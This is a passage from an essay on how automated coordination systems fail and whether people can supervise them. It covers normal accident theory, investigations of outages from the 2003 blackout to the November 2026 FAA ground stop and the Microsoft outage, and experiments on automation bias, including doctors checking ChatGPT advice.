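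In this strip, the fragility follows from the arithmetic. On a large checkerboard, finding good layouts takes a computer, and they too are very sensitive to a change in where sparks land or a gap in a firebreak. *Complexity and Robustness* acknowledges that the forest is not realistic, but reports that models of this kind match the sizes of real forest fires and power cuts, which are mostly small with a few enormous exceptions. This is weak evidence for the theory, because other mechanisms produce a similar pattern. Helbing mentions one in which a system drifts towards a critical point by itself, like a pile of sand that grows until it slides.

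The model suggests, by analogy, that planners who tune a city's food warehouses and supply routes to ten years of ordinary storms may do worse in an unusual flood than if they had not tuned them at all.

### Can a well-run organisation avoid such accidents?

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, working together at Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow because they did dangerous work with few disasters. These were American air traffic control, the power company Pacific Gas and Electric and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations at sea, where crews had to be safe and very fast in an unstable environment, as the most extreme activity the three studied.

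Their *high-reliability* research, and the work that followed it, attributes this success to how people behave. The staff look for small failures before they grow, learn from their mistakes, and let whoever has the most relevant experience lead in a crisis. They also keep backups for people as well as equipment. Thorough training in common rules offers a way out of Perrow's dilemma, because the organisation can stay centralised and still trust the people on deck to act on their own.

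Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that this definition is too weak, because hazardous work could go wrong at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation with one fatal accident every day could still qualify. They recommend comparing accident rates instead, and note that the rate for landings on aircraft carriers is rather high.

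Dulac and colleagues also argue that the organisations in these studies were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited contact between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can delay its flights or send them elsewhere. La Porte himself wrote, in a paper with Paula Consolini, that the staff knew almost everything technical about their work, which hardly fits Perrow's idea of complex interactions. If Dulac and colleagues are right, the good safety records support Perrow's advice to loosen the coupling, but would be little evidence of whether training and culture can protect a system that stays tightly coupled.

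The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in a 1993 book on accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. High-reliability theory fared worse, according to Perrow, who had proposed the rival theory. Sagan found that training was often ineffective, that the organisations frequently failed to learn from accidents, and that group interests and pressure to get the job done took priority over safety. He later argued that backups may do more harm than good.

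But there has never been an accidental nuclear detonation. Leveson and colleagues point out that Sagan's near misses could be interpreted as evidence that the world was lucky or that the safeguards worked. We can't tell which from the lack of detonations alone. If accidental detonations occurred at random, on average once every twenty years, there would still be a 5% chance of going sixty years without one. The record makes much higher rates unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a rate that most people would find terrifying.

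Normal accident theory is hard to falsify. An accident seems to confirm it, and a long period without one is consistent with Perrow's claim that such accidents are rare. Perrow also classes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of Challenger as avoidable blunders rather than system accidents. He may well be right, but the theory then does not explain several of the worst industrial disasters of its time.

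The theory seems to predict that complex, tightly coupled industries will have more accidents than others. Leveson and colleagues object that commercial aviation, which Perrow's chart rates as high-risk, is remarkably safe, while mining, which he rates much lower, has historically been very dangerous. The comparison is not entirely fair, since miners can die in simple accidents that the theory was never meant to cover. A more serious problem, which Perrow admitted in a footnote, is that he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled each system was partly from how often it had accidents. If so, the match between his ratings and accident rates is not evidence for the theory.

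A fair test of the theory would rate the design of individual plants before looking at their accident records. Perrow reports that Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker did something similar for the petroleum industry in 1999 and that their results supported him. So the theory can be tested on particular designs, even if the claim that some industries are bound to have accidents cannot.

The narrower form is also more useful for the fragility claim, because it treats coupling as something people choose. For example, spacecraft designers deliberately keep their systems loosely coupled, although Perrow's chart puts space missions among tightly coupled systems. Leveson and colleagues accept that loose designs are often less efficient. A supermarket chain that closes its manual planning team to match a rival's costs has the same incentive to cut the spare stock and time that would stop a fault from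 spreading.

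## What happened when automated coordination failed?

Five episodes since 2003 have left detailed records of automated coordination failing: a blackout, a stock market crash, a failure of British flight planning, an outage at Amazon's cloud business and a cluster of American failures in November 2026. Most of the detail comes from official investigators or from the companies involved, who know the most about what went wrong but have reputations to protect.

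### The North American blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. In its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), a joint US–Canadian task force traced the failure to northern Ohio. The utility FirstEnergy ran the transmission lines there from a control room in Akron, where operators relied on software to alert them when a line failed.

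At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software stalled without any sign, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. The server running it failed at 2:41. A backup server took over, with the program still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the servers shortly after three, but they didn't ask the control room whether the alarms were working.

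Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines failed. A power line heats up and sags as it carries more current, and FirstEnergy had let the trees beneath its lines grow too tall. One line was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it touched a tree. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring utilities phoned to ask what was happening, but the operators saw no alarms and mostly trusted their screens. At about 3:42, almost an hour and a half after the software stalled, they realised that the alarms weren't working.

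Another large line failed at 4:06, and after that the cascade was too fast for anyone to stop. In about seven minutes it reached New York and Ontario, and more than 500 generating units shut down. Much of the shutdown came from protective relays working as intended, disconnecting lines and generators before they suffered damage. The disconnections also stopped the failure from spreading further, and most of New England kept its power.

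The investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06. That is about 2% of the 61,800 megawatts the blackout eventually cut off. The operators could have made that cut if they had known they needed to.

Recovery was much slower, partly because most power stations need electricity to start. Engineers worked outward from hydroelectric plants at Niagara and on the St Lawrence that had kept running, and reconnected customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand matched. New York City had all its power back after about 29 hours. Some other parts of the United States waited up to four days, and Ontario had rolling power cuts for more than a week.

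The task force cites estimates that the blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) compared deaths in New York City with the number expected for the time of year. They estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths there, far more than officials had attributed to it at the time.

The alarm software had a *race condition*, an error that occurs only when two processes use the same data at the wrong moment. Its maker, General Electric, told the journalist Kevin Poulsen for *Tracking the Blackout Bug* (2004) that the software had run for more than three million hours without the error occurring.

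### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

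The trouble with tying sales to trading volume is that high volume doesn't necessarily mean many buyers. Suppose other traders exchange 50,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 4,500. If high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, the program sells 9,000 in the next minute, even though there are no new buyers. Something like this happened that day. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they had before.

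The fall spread to individual shares through firms that trade them against index contracts. As prices moved sharply, many firms' programs paused automatically, and staff had to decide whether the prices were real before restarting the programs. With few buyers left, some shares sold for one cent to dealers who had posted placeholder bids without expecting anyone to accept them. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below the shares' 2:40 prices.

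The Dow Jones index was at one point down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, but it regained most of the sudden loss within about twenty minutes. At 2:45 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the index contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover when trading resumed. That evening the exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from the 2:40 level but let the others stand, including sales at a 59% loss.

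People still disagree about the cause. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with large orders that he meant to cancel, and US authorities said he had contributed to the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that the high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. If this is right, programs can take part in a crash while behaving as they normally do.

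### The British flight-plan failure of August 2023

NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control, uses software to turn airlines' flight plans into data for controllers' screens. At 8:32 a.m. on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Two points on the route, one in North Dakota and one in Normandy, had the same code, DVL.

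The software had to identify the part of the route that crossed British airspace. The filed plan did not include the point where the aircraft would leave that airspace, so the software searched for the next point on the route, a waypoint in Normandy labelled DVL. It instead found a waypoint in North Dakota with the same label, which put the aircraft's exit from British airspace before its entry. The software then stopped, as it was designed to do rather than give controllers bad data. The backup took over, processed the same plan and stopped too, all within 20 seconds.

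Stopping was a safe response to bad data, but rejecting the one flight plan and processing the rest would have been enough. The system had handled more than 15 million flight plans without this problem. A second copy of the software protects against a broken computer, but it will usually fail on the same input as the first.

Controllers still had radar and radio, and the system held four hours of processed flight plans. NATS therefore had about four hours to notice the fault, understand it and restart, but it took about six.

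*Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, explains part of the delay. The engineer on call was at home, could not do a full restart from there, and took about an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not contact the software's manufacturer, which could identify the problem, for more than four hours.

Staff could enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, a small fraction of the normal flow. NATS had to restrict traffic to match, and it lifted the last restrictions shortly after 6 p.m. According to the review, the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, many of whom were stuck for days because the airlines had no spare seats in a holiday week.

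### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other organisations. Many of its own services and its customers' programs store data in a database called DynamoDB. Both find the database by looking up its address in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how the entry for that address disappeared for the company's Northern Virginia data centres.

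Because DynamoDB runs on a huge and changing set of machines, AWS had automated the updates to its directory entry. One program, the Planner, made lists of working addresses. Another, the Enactor, published them, and AWS ran three copies of it so that the work could continue if one failed.

Late on 19 October, one Enactor fell far behind. Another published a newer list and started to delete old ones. As it did so, the slow Enactor replaced the newer list with its outdated one, which the clean-up then deleted because it was old. This left the database with no address, and the programs could not repair the entry. The failure was another race condition, between copies of the Enactor that AWS ran to make the system safer.

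The errors began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the directory problem within 50 minutes and manually restored the entry by 2:25 a.m., but by then other systems were having problems. The service that starts new virtual servers must check in regularly with its physical machines, which requires the database. When the database returned, so many checks were overdue that they timed out before finishing and rejoined the queue. AWS says it had no established recovery procedure for this situation. Engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the service until the queue cleared.

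Later that morning, automatic health checks began to remove working servers whose network connections were not yet ready. Engineers restored that capacity by turning off the automatic removal. Normal service returned shortly after 2 p.m., more than 14 hours after the errors began.

Ookla, whose Downdetector website collects complaints about outages, counted more than 17 million reports worldwide. The outage disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites, and Hindustan Times notes that some smart beds overheated or got stuck upright. The number of complaints is a poor measure of harm, since a missed payment may matter far more than a frozen game.

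### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of September 2001. The problem was in the network that carries radar data and radio signals to 22 regional centres. These centres guide high-altitude aircraft and pass each one from one controller's screen to the next, as Boston 25 News' *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* explains.

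The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a preliminary explanation on 1 December. According to WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, the disruption began with a routine replacement of copper wire by optical fibre at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. A technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, tried and failed to install a new router there on 21 October. The technician tried again on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre line kept the router from configuring itself. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a flood of messages from a backup copper line.

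Older equipment elsewhere on the network could not handle the connection attempts, which reached about 1,000 every four to five seconds, a modest rate for modern equipment. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres and at several of the facilities that guide aircraft near airports, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. At times the trouble affected both the main and the backup lines.

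Unlike the operators in Akron, the controllers could see that something was wrong. The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026) puts the first trouble at 3:36 p.m. Eastern time and the order to stop departures at 3:54, only 18 minutes later. Daily Baltic points out that people made that decision because they did not want to keep launching aircraft with unreliable radar and radio.

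About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that controllers and pilots used the systems that still worked to bring them down safely. Chokshi's *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights* lists other ways to communicate if the radio fails completely, including text messages, satellite links and coloured lights from the control tower. These are good enough to land the aircraft already flying, but an airport could hardly handle a normal day's traffic using coloured lights.

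L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a site in Amarillo, Texas, where a router installed three weeks earlier had also malfunctioned. The network then stabilized. Technicians reconfigured about 60 similar routers as a precaution, disabling the function that had caused the flood. The FAA allowed departures again at 8:15 p.m., 4 hours and 21 minutes after the order.

Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day by the FAA's count, although not all because of the stop. The FAA normally handles more than 44,000 flights a day, according to The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026). Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel to* reports that cancellations passed 16,000 when later days were included.

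#### Who was to blame?

Everyone involved agrees that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network, but they disagree about what caused the flood. Bedford blames a bad installation and configuration. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it has asked the manufacturer to change the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new router, says the router worked as the installer had configured it and that nobody has asked it for a software change.

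In the Senate on 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the nationwide ground stop on the contractor's error and weak monitoring of the network, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. He said L3Harris had not yet handed over its logs. Without them, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

The parties also have a lot of money at stake. L3Harris earns about $1 billion a year from running the network, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, and Duffy was asking Congress for another $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. He gains if people blame old equipment. But the network's age can't be the whole explanation, because the trouble started when someone connected a new device to it.

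More important for the fragility claim, one installation at a rural radio site could disturb most of the country's regional centres. Bedford called this "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design. L3Harris had put the same kind of router into service 68 times without trouble, but that was only about 2% of the more than 3,600 it planned to convert.

The FAA had also had a warning in November 2009, when another router replacement disrupted flight planning across the country. eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure* shows that staff noticed the trouble within eight minutes but struggled to find the source, partly because an alarm for overloaded processors did not go off. The FAA responded with new safeguards for network changes. Asked about them in 2026, Bedford said, "I don't think those have been effective", according to WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad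 installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*.

### Microsoft and the other failures of November 2026

A day before the ground stop, hundreds of millions of people began to lose access to their email. Microsoft's Exchange Online, the mail service behind Outlook, was down from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, along with the services that depend on it. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries.

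Microsoft's account starts in July, when the company installed a fix on its gateway servers, which pass users' connections to its services. The fix contained a defect that could make a busy server freeze. Microsoft's tests missed it because they mostly used less powerful machines, and the defect was worse on newer ones with more processor cores. The defect did no visible harm for more than three months.

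On 12 November three things increased the load on these servers. Microsoft's Teams service had switched to the gateway that also handled email, about 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and North America reached its daily peak. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes a Microsoft executive who said the missing capacity "had no impact on its own". With 14% of the servers gone, each remaining server carries about 16% more load.

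When servers froze, an automatic system sent their traffic to the ones still working, which then froze too. This is a clear example of a branching cascade, since each failure directly raised the chance of the next. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. If 80% of the servers stop and the rest take over all the traffic, each has to carry five times its usual load. Barriers meant to confine the failure to one group of servers did not work.

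Engineers needed about three hours to see that the problem was the number of frozen servers rather than a surge in traffic. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), staff had to take each server out of service, restart it, install a patch, restart it again and put it back. Repaired servers then received a backlog of waiting connections and froze again, much as Amazon's overdue checks had kept returning to the queue.

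The outage disrupted hundreds of British hospitals, surgeries and community health services. Hospitals cancelled some operations, some staff turned to paper records, and there were problems with urgent referrals, including those for cancer. Nobody has yet published an estimate of the effect on patients' health.

The consultancy Anderson Economic Group put the economic loss from Microsoft's Outlook outage at about $7 billion, or roughly $16 for each of Microsoft 365's 430 million users. That figure is within reason for a lost day of email, but such estimates can easily count work as lost when people did it a day later. Microsoft eventually delivered the delayed messages, and Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that none were lost.

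Other failures followed within days. A Wall Street Journal analysis, as summarised by the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, lists an 18-hour outage at the payroll service Workday and problems with JPMorgan Chase's online banking, United Airlines' tools for contacting pilots, Apple Pay and a classified network at the National Security Agency. The public explanations for these failures are much less detailed than those for the ground stop or the Microsoft outage.

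### Was AI involved?

Many people suspected that AI was behind these failures, partly because the FAA had recently begun introducing an AI tool called SMART. Its maker, Air Space Intelligence, quickly denied any connection, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). A company's denial is weak evidence by itself, but the FAA's explanation doesn't involve SMART. Microsoft likewise said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI". Saman Zonouz, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, told Daily Sabah that public information does not establish that AI was directly involved in the recent disruptions.

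A more plausible suspicion is that AI contributed indirectly. AI tools now find security flaws very quickly, so companies may rush out repairs, and a rushed repair can break something else. CursDeGuvernare reports that by November Microsoft had fixed almost as many flaws as in all of the previous year. Josh Tyrangiel, who wrote a book about the uses of AI, told the Journal that some of the disruption comes from organisations' own efforts to fix such flaws. Hindustan Times says only that emergency patching "may be a factor".

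The two best-documented failures don't fit this explanation well. Microsoft's defect did come from a fix, but the company rolled it out over several weeks, and none of its published statements link the fix to a flaw that AI had found. The router in Arkansas was part of a project to replace old telephone wiring. The Journal's analysis lists faulty updates and badly applied fixes among the causes of the November failures, so patching may have played a part in some of the smaller ones. But as of early December 2026, no published investigation had traced any of them to hurried patching of flaws found by AI.

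A cluster of failures like this isn't strong evidence of a common cause, although a real link could still turn up. Senator Josh Hawley said he found it hard to believe that so many failures were a coincidence. To illustrate with an invented rate, suppose that large failures happen independently, at an average of two a month. The chance of seven or more in a given month is then about 0.5%, but the chance of at least one such month in ten years is about 42%. People also pay more attention to small outages after a big one, so the cluster probably looked larger than it was.

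### What the failures have in common

The cases differ a great deal in speed, but all except the flash crash took much longer to repair than to spread.

| Failure | Time to spread | When people knew what to fix | Time to restore service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, 2003 | 7 minutes, after an hour of line failures | Too late to prevent it | 29 hours in New York City, up to 4 days elsewhere |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Minutes | Still disputed | About 20 minutes |
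| British flight plans, 2023 | 20 seconds | After more than 4 hours | About 6 hours |
| Amazon, 2025 | Almost immediate | After 50 minutes for the first fault | More than 14 hours |
| US ground stop, 2026 | Less than 20 minutes | During the stop, though the cause took weeks | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Less than 2 hours | After about 3 hours | Almost 24 hours |

Backups often failed along with the systems they protected. FirstEnergy's second server took over a program that had already stalled, the second British computer failed on the same flight plan as the first, and American controllers had trouble on both their main and backup lines. At Amazon and Microsoft, measures meant to keep the service running contributed to the outages. These cases are better evidence for the theory of common-cause failure than for any estimate of how often single components break.

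The underlying flaws had also stayed hidden through three million hours of operation at General Electric's customers and 15 million flight plans at NATS. Those records were evidence that the systems worked in ordinary conditions, but not that they would work in the rare conditions that exposed the flaws.

All the cases support the second link of the fragility claim, that machines can fail widely and together, but they also show that such failures have limits. Most of New England kept power in 2003, Canada's air traffic control had no trouble in November 2026, and US officials said the ground stop was unrelated to the Microsoft outage, which had ended a few hours earlier.

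The British case is the best evidence for the first link, dependence on the machine. NATS had staff who knew how to enter flight plans by hand, but at 60 an hour they were far too slow to replace the software. Amazon's customers had even less to fall back on, because nobody can look up millions of computer addresses by hand.

The evidence is mixed on the third link, that people cannot take over in time. No one ran any of these services by hand at close to normal volume. In Ohio, people did not notice the trouble in time, and during the flash crash the worst was over before most people could react. But American controllers noticed quickly, stopped departures and used damaged equipment to land thousands of aircraft. They had an override and a fallback good enough to end the day safely, but not to keep the airlines flying.

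People also didn't need to take over for long, because they could repair the machines. They restored all of these services, although in the flash crash traders came back only after an automatic five-second pause. Engineers rebuilt the grid from Niagara, corrected Amazon's directory by hand and restarted Microsoft's servers in groups. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the claim, but the repair crews could rely on other infrastructure that still worked. The NATS engineer could drive to the office, for example, and Amazon's staff had electricity. A failure that also took away power, phones or transport would be a harder test.

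Only the blackout gives much support to the fourth link, large and lasting harm. It killed people, Ontario declared a state of emergency, and power was short there for more than a week. That puts it near the lower end of what counts as a national emergency, but the region recovered fully. The other four episodes cost a lot of money and ruined many people's plans, and some patients may have been harmed in November 2026, but services were back within a day or so.

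### The failures that nobody studies

These five episodes are a very unrepresentative sample, because investigators write long reports about disasters and short ones, if any, about ordinary days. Bedford told Congress that the FAA's network "breaks every day" somewhere and that spare equipment usually keeps this from affecting flights. Taken literally, that means more than 300 faults a year, compared with two nationwide stops for technical reasons since 2001. He was asking for money to replace the network, so he had a reason to make it sound bad. Still, someone who read only about the nationwide stops would badly underestimate how often the system keeps working despite a fault.

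Failures that fall between daily faults and national news get little study outside the industry. In September 2026 a circuit failed at a regional air traffic facility, and operators found that a construction crew had cut 600 feet of their backup fibre line. Demirjian, in *Ground stop highlights chronic vulnerabilities in US air traffic system*, reports that airlines cancelled more than 430 flights before technicians fixed the problem several hours later. If the backup line had been intact, passengers would probably never have heard of the first fault, and the public would not have learned how close the facility came to losing both the circuit and its backup.

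The missing records make it hard to tell whether the danger is large or small. Even if each failure of this size had a 45% chance of ending without recovery, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing five recoveries out of five. With a thousand comparable recoveries on record, without exception, the same reasoning would lower that 45% to 0.3%. Operators may well have had that many, but hardly anyone has counted them or checked how many were close calls.

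## Can people supervise automated systems well enough to catch their errors?

An organisation that hands coordination to a machine usually keeps somebody to watch it and catch its mistakes. This works only if that person can notice an error, understand it and act before it does harm. The operators in Akron in 2003 took almost an hour and a half to notice the error. By then, psychologists had been warning for two decades that people are badly suited to this kind of job.

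### The ironies of automation

The classic warning is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process industries such as chemical manufacturing. Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer can automate only the tasks he knows how to specify, so the operators keep an arbitrary set of tasks. They also have to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

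Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. The designer can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Even an alert operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The machine decides faster than she can and uses more information, so she can't check its reasoning as it goes. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the company bought the machine because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what standard she should apply.

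An operator who takes over from a failing machine needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual, but she is probably neither. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over during a failure has no time for that, and she may be out of practice. If a reading swings after she acts, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or her own correction was clumsy.

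The most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. That spending could offset some of the savings that led a company to automate.

Bainbridge reasoned from general psychology and a few studies of industrial operators, and offered no accident figures. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, borrowed her title for a 2017 review, *Ironies of Automation*, in which he matched several of her predictions to real accidents.

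The officers of one cruise ship entered the wrong sea conditions into its automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander. The captain and his deputy raised the steering limit to silence the alarms, then left the bridge to the second mate. When the turns got worse, the mate switched to manual steering, as operators learn to do. His corrections made each swing larger than the last, until the ship leaned 24 degrees and 298 of the 4,454 people aboard were injured. Bainbridge had predicted that an operator who took over might set the process oscillating in this way.

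Strauch also found three airliner crashes, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which pilots relied on an automatic throttle to control the speed and did not notice that the speed was wrong. The same mistake rarely causes three crashes, because airlines study accident reports closely. In the 2009 crash near Amsterdam, the crew had selected 144 knots, but the aircraft slowed to 107 before it crashed, killing nine people. In the 2013 crash at San Francisco, something the pilot did had stopped the throttle from controlling the speed, and the only sign was a small change on a display. The manufacturer had not told airlines that this could happen.

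But flying became much safer over the same years. Strauch recalls that when Bainbridge wrote, two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States. As of 2017, the country's most recent fatal crash of a commercial jet was the one in San Francisco. He gives some of the credit to automatic warnings about nearby mountains and other aircraft. Automation prevents many accidents, but poor supervision can still cause others.

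### Experiments on missed errors

Measuring how often people miss a machine's errors takes experiments, because accident reports leave out the errors that people catch, as when a pilot notices a low speed and adds power. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic routine that was supposed to detect malfunctions sometimes missed one.

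Some participants worked with an automated routine whose reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, its reliability switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at catching the malfunctions it missed, apparently because its consistency had led them to stop checking it.

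When watching was their only task, people caught malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. This qualifies Bainbridge's argument, since divided attention seems to explain much of the failure to catch malfunctions. But a half-hour laboratory session is weak evidence of how well people monitor in the fifth hour of a night shift, and few organisations pay someone only to watch.

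A few years later, psychologists measured what happens when a machine both monitors a system and gives advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a flight simulation with 80 students. Half had an automatic aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on another six.

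Skitka defines an *omission error* as missing a problem because the aid did not report it. Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it did not report, while students without it missed 3%. A *commission error* is following a wrong instruction from the aid despite contrary evidence. Students did so 65% of the time, and almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

The aid still improved the total score. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They scored 83 against 72 on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about 6 against 12 on the rest. So the aid prevented about eleven mistakes and caused about six. If each of those six did twice as much harm as each mistake it prevented, the aid would have made things worse overall. The city that replaced its hundred dispatchers also had better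 results on average but worse ones in the bad cases.

The students relied on the aid even though they thought it announced only about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain these results very well. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring.

The participants were students earning course credit, but professionals make similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes pilots on a simulated flight who received a false engine-fire message and had five other indicators that could have confirmed a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, though they said afterwards that such a message wasn't enough to act on. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that some airline pilots in their study also "remembered" confirming signs that had never appeared. Operators'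 own accounts are therefore a poor measure of how carefully they checked.

Automated aids in laboratory studies also make errors far more often than most real systems do. Skitka's aid was wrong 12 times in 100, whereas the British flight-plan software had handled 15 million plans before one caused it to stop. If a clerk checks 200 decisions a day and the machine gets one in 100,000 wrong, she will encounter an error about once in two working years. She is unlikely to be as alert as a student who saw a dozen errors in an afternoon, though some real failures, such as a blank screen, are much easier to spot.

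Other experiments varied how much of a task the machine did. Some machines only filtered or analysed information, while others chose an action or carried it out. Across 18 such experiments, more automation was associated with better routine performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1). It was also associated with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to resume the work, though this correlation was −0.34 and came from only nine experiments.

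The harm appeared most likely once the machine went from analysing a situation to selecting a response. For a delivery dispatcher, this would mean going from software that shows which shops are running low to software that picks which lorry to send. But Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that depend on interactions missing from a simple task. The experiments are good evidence that the trade-off exists, but they are a poor guide to its size in a real control room.

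### Checking the output of language models

Skitka's students could look at a gauge that was always right, but someone checking a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, often has only a fluent answer and her own knowledge to rely on.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in AI advice. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT that they could use or ignore. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Half were randomly assigned to receive sound advice on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six.

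Doctors given sound advice scored about 85% on average, and those given flawed advice scored about 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points. This kind of course therefore did not reliably protect doctors from flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

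The trial was small and used written cases, so the doctors could not examine anyone or order a test. It had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better alone. A good model would not normally be wrong in half of its cases. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but each might be harder to catch.

Doctors also reject good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, found a median score of 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Telling people to trust AI less would lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones, unless they can tell the two apart.

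Experience helps people catch an automated system's errors, but not enough. In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

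People may also react differently when they think of a machine as intelligent. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes an experiment in which teams photographed targets with a simulated drone. Each team had two participants and an actor posing as an AI system. When a display failed, the participants worked around it by passing each other the missing information. They had more trouble when the supposed AI misunderstood their requests, as it sometimes did. Some teams repeated their request until it worked, but many gave up and flew on without the photograph. Some participants assumed they were at fault, because they were new to the task and thought the AI must know better.

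### What happens outside the laboratory

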